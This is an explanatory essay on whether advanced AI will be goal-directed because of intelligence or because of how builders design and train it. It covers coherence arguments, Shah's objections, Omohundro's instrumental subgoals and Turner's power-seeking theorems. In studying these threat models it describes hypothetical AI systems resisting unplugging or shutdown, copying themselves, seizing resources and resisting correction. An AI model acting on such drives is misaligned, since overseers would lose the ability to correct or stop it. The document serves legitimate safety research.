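# Will AI Have Goals Because of Intelligence or Because of How People Build It?

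## Two kinds of argument that AI will have goals

Much of the worry about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rests on the assumption that a very capable system will have goals and will keep pursuing them when people want it to stop. Writers on AI safety have defended this assumption in two ways. Some think that any sufficiently intelligent system must have goals. Others think that intelligence doesn't imply goals, and expect AI to have them only because of what people want from it and how they train it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, drew this distinction in a series of posts in 2018 and 2019, and a good deal of later writing responds to him.

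### Intelligence, agents and goal-directed behaviour

Ordinary speech runs cleverness, activity and purpose together, because people usually have all of them at once. Machines often have one without the others.

Intelligence here means the ability to predict the world and to work out which actions lead to which results, whether or not the system then acts on this. The route planner on a phone has a modest amount of it. It compares many routes to the airport, allows for traffic and picks the quickest, but does nothing to make the driver follow it. If the driver heads for the beach instead, the planner recalculates the route. *Tool AI* is the usual name for a system like this, which gives answers, predictions or plans and leaves the acting to people.

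An agent is a system that takes actions over many steps with little human direction. A thermostat is a simple agent with almost no intelligence, which switches the boiler on and off all winter unattended. People attribute a goal to it when they say it "wants" the room at 20 degrees, and that description usually predicts its behaviour well enough. But if someone holds a candle under the sensor, the thermostat will leave the boiler off even if the room freezes. Shah makes a similar point about a calculator. Anyone who thinks it aims at correct sums should expect it to keep producing them even after it is hit with a hammer.

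Goal-directed behaviour brings about certain outcomes across varied situations, by whatever steps serve them. For example, if the van company cancels on a person moving to another city, she rings another, borrows a friend's car or postpones the move by a week. Nobody could list her steps in advance, but an acquaintance could predict with some confidence that her furniture will be in the new flat by the end of the month.

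Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) bases its working definition on that sort of predictability. A system is goal-directed if there is some goal such that one can predict its behaviour in new circumstances by asking what would best achieve that goal. Shah illustrates this with two programs that play noughts and crosses perfectly. One uses minimax, which means it searches through the possible continuations of the game and picks the move that leaves it best off against the strongest replies. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searching program still plays perfectly, while the program with the table loses to almost anyone.

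Shah admits that this definition is incomplete. "Human well-being" should count as a goal and "pick actions that start with the letter A" should not, but he knows of no theoretical rule that separates them. Without one, every object has a goal, because any behaviour maximises some utility function (a rule that gives each possible outcome a number, higher for more preferred outcomes).

### Matters of degree

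A chess program shows why a simple yes or no can't settle whether an AI has goals. Within a game, it is as goal-directed as anything people have made, and it will find ways to checkmate that its programmers never imagined. But it does nothing outside the game, and none of the moves it can make would stop a losing opponent from unplugging it.

Goal-directedness varies in breadth, which is the range of situations and actions over which the goal predicts behaviour. The chess program's goal predicts only its moves on a chessboard, while the goal of the woman moving house predicts how she deals with landlords, banks, vans and the weather. Goal-directedness also varies in horizon, which is how far ahead the outcomes lie. A thermostat's outcomes are minutes away, the woman's are weeks or months away, and those of a government's pension reform may be decades away.

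Systems also differ in whose goal they serve. A removal man works hard to get the furniture to York, but if the customer changes her mind he drives to Leeds instead, and he has no reason to talk her out of it. Shah once classed an AI assistant of this sort as not goal-directed, because it pursues whatever its user is pursuing. A reader objected that doing what another agent likes is also a goal. In the discussion under *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Shah largely conceded that the term could apply but kept the distinction, which seems right. A system that takes its goals from its user may be fully goal-directed in how it pursues them, but it could respond very differently from a system with a fixed goal when the user tells it to stop.

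The AI researcher Richard Ngo has broken the idea down further, into six abilities that a system can have in any amount:

- self-awareness, an understanding that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
- planning, the consideration of many possible sequences of behaviour, long ones included;
- consequentialism, the choice among plans by the value of their outcomes;
- scale, a sensitivity to effects that are far away or far in the future;
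- coherence, the internal unity to carry out the one plan it judges best;
- flexibility, the capacity to change the plan as circumstances change.

Ngo does not present the list as complete, but it is useful because it shows how a system can have some of the six traits and lack others. A calculator probably has none of them. A satellite navigation system is slightly consequentialist, since it reroutes people around congestion. A system that has learned only from abstract descriptions of the world might model physics very well but not include itself in the model. People are highly self-aware, but their goals conflict and drift, which makes them less coherent. According to Ngo, a question-answering machine could lack either planning or consequentialism and still answer very well.

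### Where the goals would come from

With the terms in place, the two kinds of argument come apart cleanly. In Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), one kind runs from intelligence straight to goals: knowing that a system is intelligent is enough to infer that it is goal-directed. Its usual support is a coherence argument, an argument that a system which avoids choices that are worse for it by its own preferences must act as an expected utility maximiser. (An expected utility maximiser is a system whose choices one can describe as picking the highest average utility, weighted by probability.)

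Shah's counterexample to this inference is a hypothetical system that predicts the future very accurately and contains all the knowledge needed to steer events. None of this affects what the system does, so it might just twitch. It is intelligent by the definition above, but it has no goals.

People tend to give one of two replies. The first is that something that never uses its knowledge should not be called intelligent. This makes goals part of the definition of intelligence, and Shah asks why anyone should build something "intelligent" in this sense if a different machine would be as useful and less dangerous. The second reply is that nobody would build something that never uses its knowledge, because it would be useless. Shah fully agrees, but points out that this argument rests on "particular empirical facts about humans (or perhaps agent-building processes more generally)" rather than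 on intelligence itself.

The remark in brackets separates two sorts of fact. Facts about humans concern what people choose to build, including what customers will pay for, what investors and armies ask for, and which risks a company will accept. Shah thinks such facts make goal-directed AI likely. Facts about agent-building processes concern what a method of building AI produces without anyone intending it. Developers of modern AI set up a training process that adjusts an enormous set of numbers until the system performs well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then test the system to find out how it behaves. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score, while imitation learning trains the system to reproduce the behaviour or text of others. Either might leave a system with goals that nobody specified.

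Ngo distinguishes a system's design objective, which is what the process selected it to do well, from its own goals, which are what it is trying to bring about. The two can differ completely. Evolution gave insects instincts that sustain complicated societies, though no insect is aiming to sustain one. Ngo suspects that the programs playing video games at a professional level when he wrote were similar, able to win without understanding what winning is. He thinks agency is a set of capabilities that training will develop only if it selects for them. The human visual system, he notes, does very sophisticated work and is not especially goal-directed. But he also thinks developers could select for agency, even unintentionally, by training a system in an open-ended environment where long-range strategy earns better scores.

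Others focus on how AI systems are produced. A December 2025 post from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, starts from the principle that we should expect AI systems to have whatever motivations lead to behaviour that gets those motivations selected. In *The Selfish Machine*, which draws on work with Simon Friederich, Boudry (2025) would ask one question before deciding whether to fear a computer cleverer than any human, namely whether natural selection produced it. These are claims about how particular systems come to be, and a person could accept either while denying that intelligence alone implies anything about goals.

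Another view falls between the logical argument and the empirical one. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) defines being goal-directed as "consistently doing whatever makes certain favored outcomes more likely" and argues, against Shah, that coherence arguments do bear on such behaviour. AI Impacts, the research group she writes for, concludes in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) that the arguments suggest some pressure towards goal-directedness in systems that already have a minimal amount of it, but do not show that advanced AI must be goal-directed. The suggested pressure comes from the fact that an entity with incoherent preferences is liable to lose things it values. One can learn how strong this pressure is, and whether anything opposes it, only by looking at actual systems.

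### How a rare design could become the common one

The empirical argument can hold even if the logical one fails. Minds without goals may be possible, perhaps even typical, but it does not follow that the danger is remote. The arithmetic below shows why, using invented numbers to make the relation exact.

Suppose that a share *g* of all the capable designs that could exist is goal-directed. Suppose also that builders are *r* times as likely to end up with any given goal-directed design as with any given design of the other sort. Then the goal-directed share among the systems that people actually build is

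*gr* / (*gr* + 1 − *g*).

For example, suppose a lottery picks which minds get built from 10,000 possible designs, of which 100 are goal-directed, so that *g* is 1%. Each of the 9,900 designs without goals gets one ticket, and each goal-directed design gets 500, so that *r* is 500. The goal-directed designs then hold 50,000 of the 59,900 tickets, so about 83% of the minds that get built will have goals, even though only 1% of the possible designs do.

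To establish that intelligence alone brings goals, one would have to show that *g* is 100%. The share of built systems with goals would then be 100% whatever the value of *r*, and builders' preferences would make no difference. Shah's twitching robot is a counterexample, so *g* is below 100%. The share among built systems could still be high or low, depending on *r*. If *g* is 1%, goal-directed systems become the majority once *r* passes 99, but they make up only about 9% when *r* is 10.

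One can split *r* in the same way as Shah's phrase. Suppose builders' deliberate choices favour goal-directed designs by a factor of 10 and their training methods by a further factor of 50, for a combined factor of 500. If builders then stopped preferring goal-directed systems but kept their training methods, the share of such systems would fall from 83% to about 34%, still far above the original 1%. A company can therefore decide in good faith to make only tools and still produce goal-directed systems because of how it trains them.

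Nobody can put real values into the formula. There is no agreed way to count possible designs, and goal-directedness comes in degrees, which a single share does not show. Even so, evidence about *g* differs in kind from evidence about *r*, and a proof about possible minds cannot replace a study of what engineers do.

### Why goals worry people, and why their source matters

The usual argument for concern, which Shah calls the Misspecified Goal argument, is that a very intelligent system can make long-term plans to achieve its goal, and that if the goal is even slightly wrong, the system will end up working against the people who made it.

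Instrumental subgoals are the reason to expect open conflict and not merely disappointing results. These are aims, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown, that help with many different final goals. Shah quotes a line that sums up the idea: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A machine whose goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to keep itself running, even if its instructions never mention survival. In the classic treatment, Omohundro (2008) included self-improvement among these subgoals and doubted that simple prohibitions would contain them. A system with a built-in aversion to rewriting its own code might hire an outside agency to do it, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and rewrite that.

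Omohundro's argument begins with goals, however. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that he defines an AI as a system with goals that it tries to accomplish by acting in the world. His conclusions about survival and resources follow from that definition, so the argument cannot also be evidence for it. Ngo adds that instrumental subgoals become dangerous only if the system's final goals are large enough to benefit from them and the system pursues those subgoals to extremes. An AI with small or short-lived aims may have little use for power, and a highly capable one whose goal is to remain subordinate to people might never seek it. A system without goals could still be harmful, since people might give it power it was not seeking.

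Shah explains why this matters in practice at the end of his series. Suppose mathematics did force every superintelligent system to maximise a utility function in some sense that mattered. The function would then be the only part of the system people could still influence, and safety would depend on choosing the right one. Shah thinks this picture led researchers, himself included, to study how a machine might learn the whole of human values, which looks extremely hard. If the goals come from builders instead, researchers could look for designs that do the useful things goal-directed systems do without being goal-directed themselves, and persuade people to build those. He does not claim that this will happen. He agrees that a system that explicitly calculates and maximises some simple utility function would raise all the classic concerns.

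### What divides the positions

The philosopher Bales suggests in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* that understanding what sort of goals, if any, an advanced AI is likely to develop is sometimes more important than having a formal model of how it makes decisions. Four positions on this question are that intelligence alone brings goals, that people will build goal-directed AI because it is useful to them, that training produces goals whether or not anyone wants them, and that capable AI can do without goals of its own. Some of these positions are compatible. Usefulness and training could both lead to AI with goals, and someone may believe that goal-free AI is possible while expecting that hardly anyone will make it.

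Only the claim about intelligence alone can be proved or refuted purely by reasoning. The rest of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact. Have people so far built mostly tools that answer and stop, or agents that carry on by themselves? Do the agents now in use pursue goals in the full sense, holding to an outcome when circumstances change, or do they repeat patterns that worked in training, like the program with the table of moves? And could builders choose otherwise, with a financial cost and a loss of capability that they and their competitors would accept?

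## The view that intelligence alone brings goals

The best argument that intelligence alone brings goals rests on the disadvantages of being inconsistent. Steve Omohundro gave a short version of it at a 2008 workshop in Memphis, transcribed in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). He predicts that a powerful enough robot built only to play chess will try to stop people from unplugging it, copy itself to other machines and steal resources, unless its designers are very careful. He thinks this holds whether they use neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms, because the same pressures act on every design.

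In a market, traders profit by exploiting a rival's inconsistent choices. Competing species exploit one another's weaknesses in a similar way, and natural selection then removes those weaknesses. But markets and evolution correct only the weaknesses that a competitor is already exploiting. An AI able to study and rewrite its own code could look for every weakness in advance, and Omohundro expects it to remove them all if doing so doesn't take too many resources. He argues that the AI would end up as an expected utility maximiser. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related coherence argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2019).

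### The money pump

A money pump is a series of trades that takes money from a system whose preferences run in a circle. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the swap. It starts with an apple and pays a trader a penny to swap it for a cherry. It then pays a penny to swap the cherry for a banana, and another to swap the banana for the original apple. It now has the apple it started with and is three cents poorer, and because its preferences haven't changed, it will accept the same trades again.

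No utility function fits these preferences. It would have to give the apple a higher number than the banana, the banana a higher number than the cherry, and the cherry a higher number than the apple, so the apple's number would have to be higher than itself. If the system preferred apples to cherries instead, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 for the apple, banana and cherry would fit its preferences, and the trader could not lead it through a cycle of trades.

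Someone with circular preferences can waste resources even if nobody swindles him. Omohundro imagines a person who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. This person drives in circles, using up time and energy without ending up better off by his own standards.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

A ranking is enough for choices between certain things, but most real choices involve risk. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that covers both. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, states it for lotteries, where a lottery is any assignment of probabilities to a finite set of outcomes. The theorem has four axioms:

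- completeness: the system can compare any two lotteries, so that it either prefers one or is indifferent between them;
- transitivity: its preferences never run in a circle;
- continuity: a small change in the probabilities never causes an abrupt reversal of preference;
- independence: if someone mixes two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, the system's preference between them stays the same.

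If a system's preferences satisfy all four, there is a function *u* that gives each outcome a number, such that the system likes lottery *L* at least as much as lottery *M* exactly when

Σ *L*(ω)*u*(ω) ≥ Σ *M*(ω)*u*(ω).

Each sum adds up the probability of each outcome ω times its utility. The system therefore chooses as if it were maximising expected utility.

For example, we can set the utility of an apple at 1 and that of a cherry at 0. If the system is indifferent between a certain banana and a lottery with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a cherry, the banana's utility must be 0.7. That value settles many other choices. The system will keep the banana if offered the same lottery with a 60% chance of an apple, but give it up if the chance is 80%. The scale is arbitrary, like Celsius or Fahrenheit, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the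 same amount to each, changes none of the choices.

Shah regards the theorem as a way to describe choices compactly. A list of a system's choices between every pair of 1,000 outcomes would have 499,500 entries. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the 1,000 outcomes holds the same information. There are infinitely many lotteries over those outcomes, but if the system satisfies the axioms, 1,000 utilities are enough to describe every choice among them. The axioms don't limit what those utilities are, so a system that satisfies them might value human happiness, paperclips or silence.

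The argument about AI adds that a system much cleverer than people could notice any inconsistency in itself that they could, and would presumably fix it if it were worth fixing. A superintelligent system should therefore look to us like an expected utility maximiser. Levine gives another reason to expect this: competition may select for agents that behave as maximisers even if nobody designed them to. Together with the Misspecified Goal argument, these claims seem to imply that superintelligence is dangerous no matter who builds it or how.

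### The robot that maximises utility by twitching

In his December 2018 objection, Shah accepts the theorem and most of this reasoning. He agrees that a superintelligent system would look like an expected utility maximiser, but points out that everything else would too.

His proof is a recipe for writing a utility function for any behaviour. Let *h* be a history, meaning everything the system has observed and done so far, and let *a* be an action it could take next. Define

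*U*(*h*, *a*) = 1 if the system would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

A hypothetical robot has no sensors or plans, only a motor that twitches left, right, left and then stops. At each step, the twitch it makes scores 1 and the alternative scores 0.

| Sequence | Score at each step | Total |
|---|---|---|
| left, right, left | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |
| left, right, right | 1 + 1 + 0 | 2 |
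| right, right, left | 0 + 1 + 1 | 2 |
| right, left, right | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 |

There are eight possible sequences, and only the one the robot performs scores 3. The robot maximises *U* perfectly, but it doesn't want anything. It won't collect batteries so that it can keep twitching, or resist being unplugged. If it had broken down after the second twitch, the recipe would have produced a different function, one that gives the highest score to a breakdown at that moment.

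The recipe needs a small change when a system's actions affect how long it runs. Suppose that twitching to the right at the first step would keep the robot from falling off a table, so that it could run for ten steps rather than three. It would miss the first point but could then collect nine, more than the three it gets from its actual behaviour. Awarding no points after the robot first departs from its actual behaviour fixes this, and the recipe then works for a system that runs for any length of time.

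A function of this sort explains nothing, because one has to know what the robot does before writing the function down. In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts Shah's argument as technically sound but compares such a function to the theory that the lady down the street is a witch and "she did it". In later work, AI Impacts also accepts that coherence is consistent with any behaviour, and *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) makes the same point about utilities over histories of actions.

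### Histories and states of the world

The recipe works because it treats whole histories as the outcomes, and this also changes what the money pump shows. The fruit-trading system ends with the apple it started with, but its history is now three swaps longer, so it has not returned to the same outcome. Perhaps it values having made three trades. Since a history never repeats, no sequence of choices can prove that the system's preferences run in a circle.

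People often pay to end up where they started. A woman who flies from Manchester to Rome, then to Athens and back to Manchester, has spent several hundred pounds and is in the same city. An airline might claim that it had money-pumped her, as AI Impacts puts it, but she wouldn't be worried, because she wanted the holiday.

The theorem rules out more behaviour if the outcomes are states of the world, meaning snapshots of how things are at one moment. Suppose the fruit-trading system cares only about which fruit and how much money it has at the end, and prefers more money to less. Three swaps then leave it with the same fruit and less money, which it likes less, so the theorem rules out its behaviour. One commenter on Shah's work gave the example of a bacterium swimming in search of food. If we assume that it gains by finding food and loses by wasting energy, coherence theorems imply a good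 deal about how it should swim, and observation could prove those predictions wrong. Shah agreed that the theorems are informative when combined with assumptions about resources, but he was objecting to an argument that assumes only that a system is intelligent.

Intelligence doesn't require a system to care only about states of the world. People also care how those states come about. Buying a painting and stealing it may put the same picture on the wall, but people don't see them as equivalent, and a chess player who rearranges the pieces while her opponent is out of the room has not won. It is therefore an added assumption that an AI will care about future states of the world, and that assumption needs separate support. An exchange under Shah's post in 2026 was largely about whether training provides it.

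Shah also offers a thought experiment that doesn't depend on his recipe, in which an AI can perfectly predict a world without chance. If superintelligent AI is dangerous in our world, it should be dangerous in that one too. But the AI never chooses between lotteries, so most of the axioms don't apply, and the theorem implies little more than that its preferences are transitive: if it ranks apples above bananas and bananas above cherries, it also ranks apples above cherries. That seems too weak to show that the AI would threaten humanity.

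### Replies to Shah

One reviewer of Shah's post thought Shah had refuted a claim that Yudkowsky never made. The reviewer took Yudkowsky to mean only that *if* an agent is goal-directed, expected utility is the right mathematics for describing it. Yudkowsky may well have meant that. Shah answered that readers had come away with the stronger claim whether or not anyone intended it. But the reviewer's reading gives up the view that intelligence alone brings goals, since it applies the theorem only to systems that already have them. The reviewer also conceded that the theorem implies little even about those systems without further constraints on their utilities.

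Shah's recipe covers even behaviour with no pattern, such as a table that lists an arbitrary response to every possible history. Another commenter argued that nobody could build such a table for a complex system. If a machine receives one yes-or-no signal at each step, there are 2^300 possible sequences after 300 steps, or about 2 × 10^90, while the observable universe holds roughly 10^80 atoms. Any real machine must therefore use a much more compact program, and the commenter suspected that compact programs for intelligent behaviour would tend to be goal-directed.

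This excludes a vast number of imaginary systems, but not the twitching robot, which needs only a few lines of code. To support his suspicion, the commenter offered the analogy that it would be hard to build a machine that understood all of mathematics except that it believed 2 + 2 = 5. That seems right, and it is a good reason to expect a capable system's beliefs to be consistent, but having consistent beliefs is different from trying to bring something about. A stronger argument would be that the most compact program for doing *useful* things in the world pursues goals. That might be true, but it depends on what builders want the program to do.

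Fernandez tries to repair the argument by defining a system as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it does so by treating it as an expected utility maximiser. He says, in effect, that anything can be modelled as a maximiser, but that this is rarely a sensible way to predict it. The easiest way to predict a chess program is to ask what one would do in its position to win, though one could in principle work through its code by hand. For the twitching robot, the shortest predicting program just prints "twitch" over and over. A program that modelled the whole world and looked for the action with the best consequences would be much longer and no more accurate. The answer depends somewhat on the programming language, but switching languages changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount.

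The definition separates chess programs from bottle caps, which the theorem can't do. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) later built a formal measure on a similar idea. Shah replied that he had suggested much the same definition himself, but that it can't support an argument about danger. He said many of his relatives predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptops want something, but have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. His example works against a definition based on what makes prediction easiest for a particular person, but less well against one based on the shortest possible program. Another reader thought a mouse should count as goal-directed but not dangerous, and suggested that the danger grows with how powerfully a system pursues its goal.

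The definition leaves open whether intelligence alone brings goals. Fernandez believes that most systems more intelligent than us will be best predicted as maximisers, but he leaves his reasons for another post. Shah's hypothetical machine, which understands the whole future but only twitches, is a counterexample by Fernandez's own test, because the shortest way to predict its behaviour is to describe the twitching and ignore what it knows.

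### Whether competent systems must maximise anything

Shah grants that a superintelligent system will look like an expected utility maximiser, but others dispute this. In his February 2023 post *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows that a system must maximise expected utility or else follow a strategy that is worse by its own preferences. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, starts from axioms about preferences and does not involve losses. Connecting the two requires showing that breaking an axiom leads to a loss, and Thornley thinks this cannot be shown for the completeness axiom.

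Suppose a system prefers a sound apple to a bruised one, but has no preference between either apple and a book. Its preferences are incomplete, so no utility function over these three things describes them. If the system ranked the book equal to both apples, the apples would have equal utility, and it would not prefer the sound one. A trader might offer the system the book for the sound apple, which it has no reason to refuse, and then the bruised apple for the book. The system would end up with something worse than it had at the start.

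It can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down. After giving up the sound apple for the book, it refuses to trade the book for the bruised apple. It still has no utility function, but the trader cannot exploit it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) likewise concludes that rational agents need not be representable as expected utility maximisers. However, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes the application of coherence theorems to future AI as contested.

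In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales rejects the argument at a different point. The version he examines has two premises. The first is that a system that doesn't maximise expected utility is open to a series of trades that guarantees it a loss. The second is that sophisticated systems are unlikely to be open to such trades, because this would interfere with acting competently. The conclusion is that sophisticated systems will probably maximise expected utility. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* draws on Bales's point that behaving as a maximiser can have large drawbacks and only limited benefits.

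The resources needed to remove irrationalities are easy to underestimate. A system that chooses one of three actions each day has about 200 trillion possible sequences of actions over a month, even without allowing for unexpected events. Comparing them all would use far more resources than the system would lose through an occasional bad trade, particularly if nobody is offering bad trades. Omohundro allows for this by saying that an AI will remove its irrationalities if doing so doesn't take too many resources. But with that qualification, a very capable system might reasonably keep some of them permanently.

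Shah says every system maximises expected utility, while Thornley says some competent systems do not, but they are counting different things as outcomes. If the outcomes are whole histories, Shah's recipe gives a utility function for the system with the apples and the book, just as it does for the twitching robot. If the outcomes are only the apples and the book, no utility function fits that system. This is a problem for the argument from coherence. If histories count as outcomes, its conclusion is true of every system and rules out no behaviour. If only something narrower counts, the conclusion rules out some behaviour but no longer follows from competence alone.

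### Turner's power-seeking theorems

Alexander Turner, Shah and other colleagues take another approach in *Optimal policies tend to seek power* (2021). They consider all the ways of assigning rewards to the states of a simple world. They prove that, in a certain sense, most of these make it best to seek power by keeping one's options open, though for some it is best to twitch or do nothing.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives a simplified account of their model. The world has a finite number of states. An agent moves from state to state by acting, and collects a reward *R*(*s*) at each state *s* it visits. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay. The power an agent has at *s* is

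Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

*V*\* is the total discounted reward the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it acted as well as possible. E is the average over the reward functions that someone considers possible. Subtracting *R*(*s*) excludes the reward for being in *s* itself, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent therefore has a lot of power in a state from which it could do well under many different reward functions.

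The theorem compares two states, A and B, where A offers at least as many options as B. This means that, after some pairs of states swap labels, every pattern of visits available from B is also available from A. The theorem applies to any collection of possible reward functions. Of all the ways to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many give A more power than B as give B more power than A, whatever the value of γ. A companion theorem shows that, under similar conditions, actions that lead to the larger set of options tend to be the best ones.

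A small example shows why this matters for shutdown. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which puts it in a single state forever, or stay on and settle in any one of *n* other states. Each of the *n* + 1 states has a different reward, and the agent is patient enough to care only about where it ends up. Shutting down is best only when the shutdown state has the highest reward, which is true in one out of every *n* + 1 possible orderings of the rewards. Staying on is therefore best in two-thirds of the orderings when there are two other states, and in 99% of them when there are 99.

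These proportions describe shuffled rewards, but builders pick a reward they hope will produce the behaviour they want. Similarly, the fact that most possible strings of letters are gibberish does not make the next novel likely to be gibberish. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem designer neutrality. He allows that choosing a good reward might be very hard, but says this needs a separate argument. The theorems also cannot show that intelligence brings goals, because every agent in the model already acts optimally to collect reward. They therefore give no reason to revise *g*, the share of capable designs that are goal-directed.

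Thorstad's second objection is that the result depends on how the modeller represents the world. The modeller could replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland has 1,000 states and the world outside has 99, then by the arithmetic of the miniature example the agent does best to enter Dreamland in about 91% of the orders. Turner's side could accept this, but then there would be an easy way to make AI harmless. Or they could reply that a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. That is surely the better reply, but it means that counting states is a poor guide to what agents will prefer, and the argument about shutdown relied on counting states.

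Thorstad also doubts that shuffling an agent's values shows much about which values it was likely to have. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he came close to being one, because his upbringing and his capacity to learn morals made that unlikely. He thinks much the same could be true of a superintelligent AI with reasonably good training. This is plausible, but the claim about training needs evidence. Part of his evidence is that GPT-4o, a chatbot he describes as far from the best, refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer sooner. However, what a chatbot says it would do is weak evidence of how a more powerful system would act.

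Even an agent that seeks power in Turner's sense might be harmless, because "power" here means only a good position from which to achieve one's goals. An agent could seek such a position to save the whales. Thorstad argues that to infer catastrophe from this kind of power-seeking, one would have to show that AI systems will want power enough to disempower humanity to get it. Turner and his colleagues only conjecture that agents that care about the distant future will tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

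In the discussion under Shah's post, Turner had already granted that people could object that real rewards don't come from his random distribution. He thought this mattered little, because we can still learn a good deal about the underlying pressures from his results. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar give a more substantial answer in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023). They consider only goals that are compatible with the rewards an agent received in training, and show that, under some simplifying assumptions, the agent is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their analysis includes builders' choices, in the form of training rewards, but it also assumes that training gives the agent a goal in the first place.

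### The argument with its condition stated

As Shah observed, Omohundro's argument assumes that the system has goals. Given that assumption, much of his reasoning holds up. A competent system that cares about how the world turns out has a reason to avoid repeating cycles of actions that waste its resources, and often some reason to pursue the instrumental subgoals as well. Grace would extend this reasoning to systems that are only partly goal-directed, since she thinks incoherent systems tend to drift towards having goals.

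None of this applies to a system that, like a route planner, has no goals for how the world turns out, however intelligent it is. To show that future AI will be more like Omohundro's chess robot than like a route planner, one would have to look at what people want AI to do for them and what their training methods produce.

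## The view that people will build goal-directed AI because it is useful

People pay for machines because they want things done, and a machine that pursues an outcome can take over more of the work than one that only gives advice. This argument does not depend on a theorem about intelligence. In the lottery of designs, it concerns *r*, the factor by which builders favour goal-directed designs over others. In January 2019, after rejecting the argument from coherence, Shah considered five arguments for the empirical claim that people will build goal-directed AI. He concluded that there were good reasons to expect goal-directed AI by default, but he had a reservation about each argument.

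### Five arguments and Shah's doubts about them

The simplest argument is that people have goals and want help with them. A baker who wants to double her sales would like an AI that works towards doubling them. Shah points out that this argument is about the baker and the AI together, so the AI itself need not be goal-directed if she supplies the direction. He admits that her share of the work may shrink. If the AI is much smarter than she is, she will probably do best to let it make most of the decisions, and it will then look mostly goal-directed. But even a small share might matter. She could tell the AI each morning what to do that day, and it could plan only as far as the evening, without aiming at next year's sales. Shah doesn't call this safe, since he thinks very powerful planning over a single day is probably dangerous.

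Goal-directed AI can also find solutions that people would miss. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to expert commentators. The program found the move by searching for whatever would win, so no person had to think of it first. Shah considers this a good argument, and says that goal-directed behaviour is one of the few known ways for AI to exceed human performance. But given the dangers, he thinks it is worth looking for other ways. A system might learn how people reason and then reason in the same way for much longer than a person could. Or it might remain unsure of the goal and ask its user whenever it faced very different options.

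Shah's best guess was that reinforcement learning would take AI past human performance. Its mathematics describes a system that chooses actions to maximise its expected reward over all future time, which sounds like goal-directedness with a very long horizon. But according to Shah, the systems of 2019 repeated whatever had worked before and usually failed in situations unlike their training. They also trained in episodes, such as a single game, so one would expect them to pursue a goal only until the episode ended. To train an AI chief executive this way, a developer would have to let it run companies from start to finish many times. Shah therefore expected an AI able to do that job to come from some other method, which might not produce goals.

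Another argument is that all the intelligent beings we know of have goals. Shah considers this very weak evidence because it is a correlation in a sample of one. The sample is larger if we include animals such as octopuses, which are clever and have a very different evolutionary history from ours. But evolution made all of these creatures through what Shah calls a relatively stupid blind search, and engineers can use other methods. The argument makes him more wary of creating AI through evolutionary search, but not much more confident that every good AI system must have goals.

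The last argument for building goal-directed AI is that a known goal makes a system predictable. Shah couldn't predict which moves Magnus Carlsen would play against him at chess, but he could predict that Carlsen would win. He finds this a strange reason to build such a system, because if a slightly wrong goal leads to catastrophe, knowing that the system has a goal mostly helps people predict the catastrophe. He adds that builders usually know much more about a system than its apparent goal, and can use this knowledge to make better predictions.

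Shah's own conclusion rests on two of these considerations. What people want from AI is easy to state as a goal, and reinforcement learning is meant to produce systems that pursue goals.

### Reasons to want a goal that nobody can change

The computer engineer Wei Dai suggested further motives in reply to Shah. People might build goal-directed AI to protect their values from drift, corruption or manipulation. They might also build it to cooperate. A group could build a machine that each member can verify represents their combined values, and groups unable to do this might fall behind economically or militarily. Finally, people might trust an AI more if it has explicit values they can check than if a distant stranger controls it.

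For example, suppose two countries share a river and have quarrelled over the water for decades. Neither would let the other's officials run the dam. Both might accept a machine that divides the water by an agreed formula, provided neither government could give it new orders. An assistant that did whatever its operator wanted would be useless here, because the countries disagree about who the operator should be.

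Unlike the baker, who wants an AI that follows her when she changes her mind, the two governments want one that ignores their later changes of mind. Dai's motives therefore lead more directly to the kind of AI that worries people, since a machine that resists manipulation might also resist correction. He thought people could protect their values without keeping them fixed, conceivably by aiming the AI at what they would want after much better reflection, but he doubted that the existing proposal for this was feasible.

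In the discussion under Shah's next post, *AI safety without goal directed behavior*, Dai argued further that an AI that defers to real people has no protection if something corrupts those people first. Shah agreed that a goal-directed AI aimed at what idealised humans would want could solve this problem, and that it was unclear whether an AI without goals could. However, few ordinary customers are in the position of the two governments, so these motives probably matter most to states, armies and large institutions.

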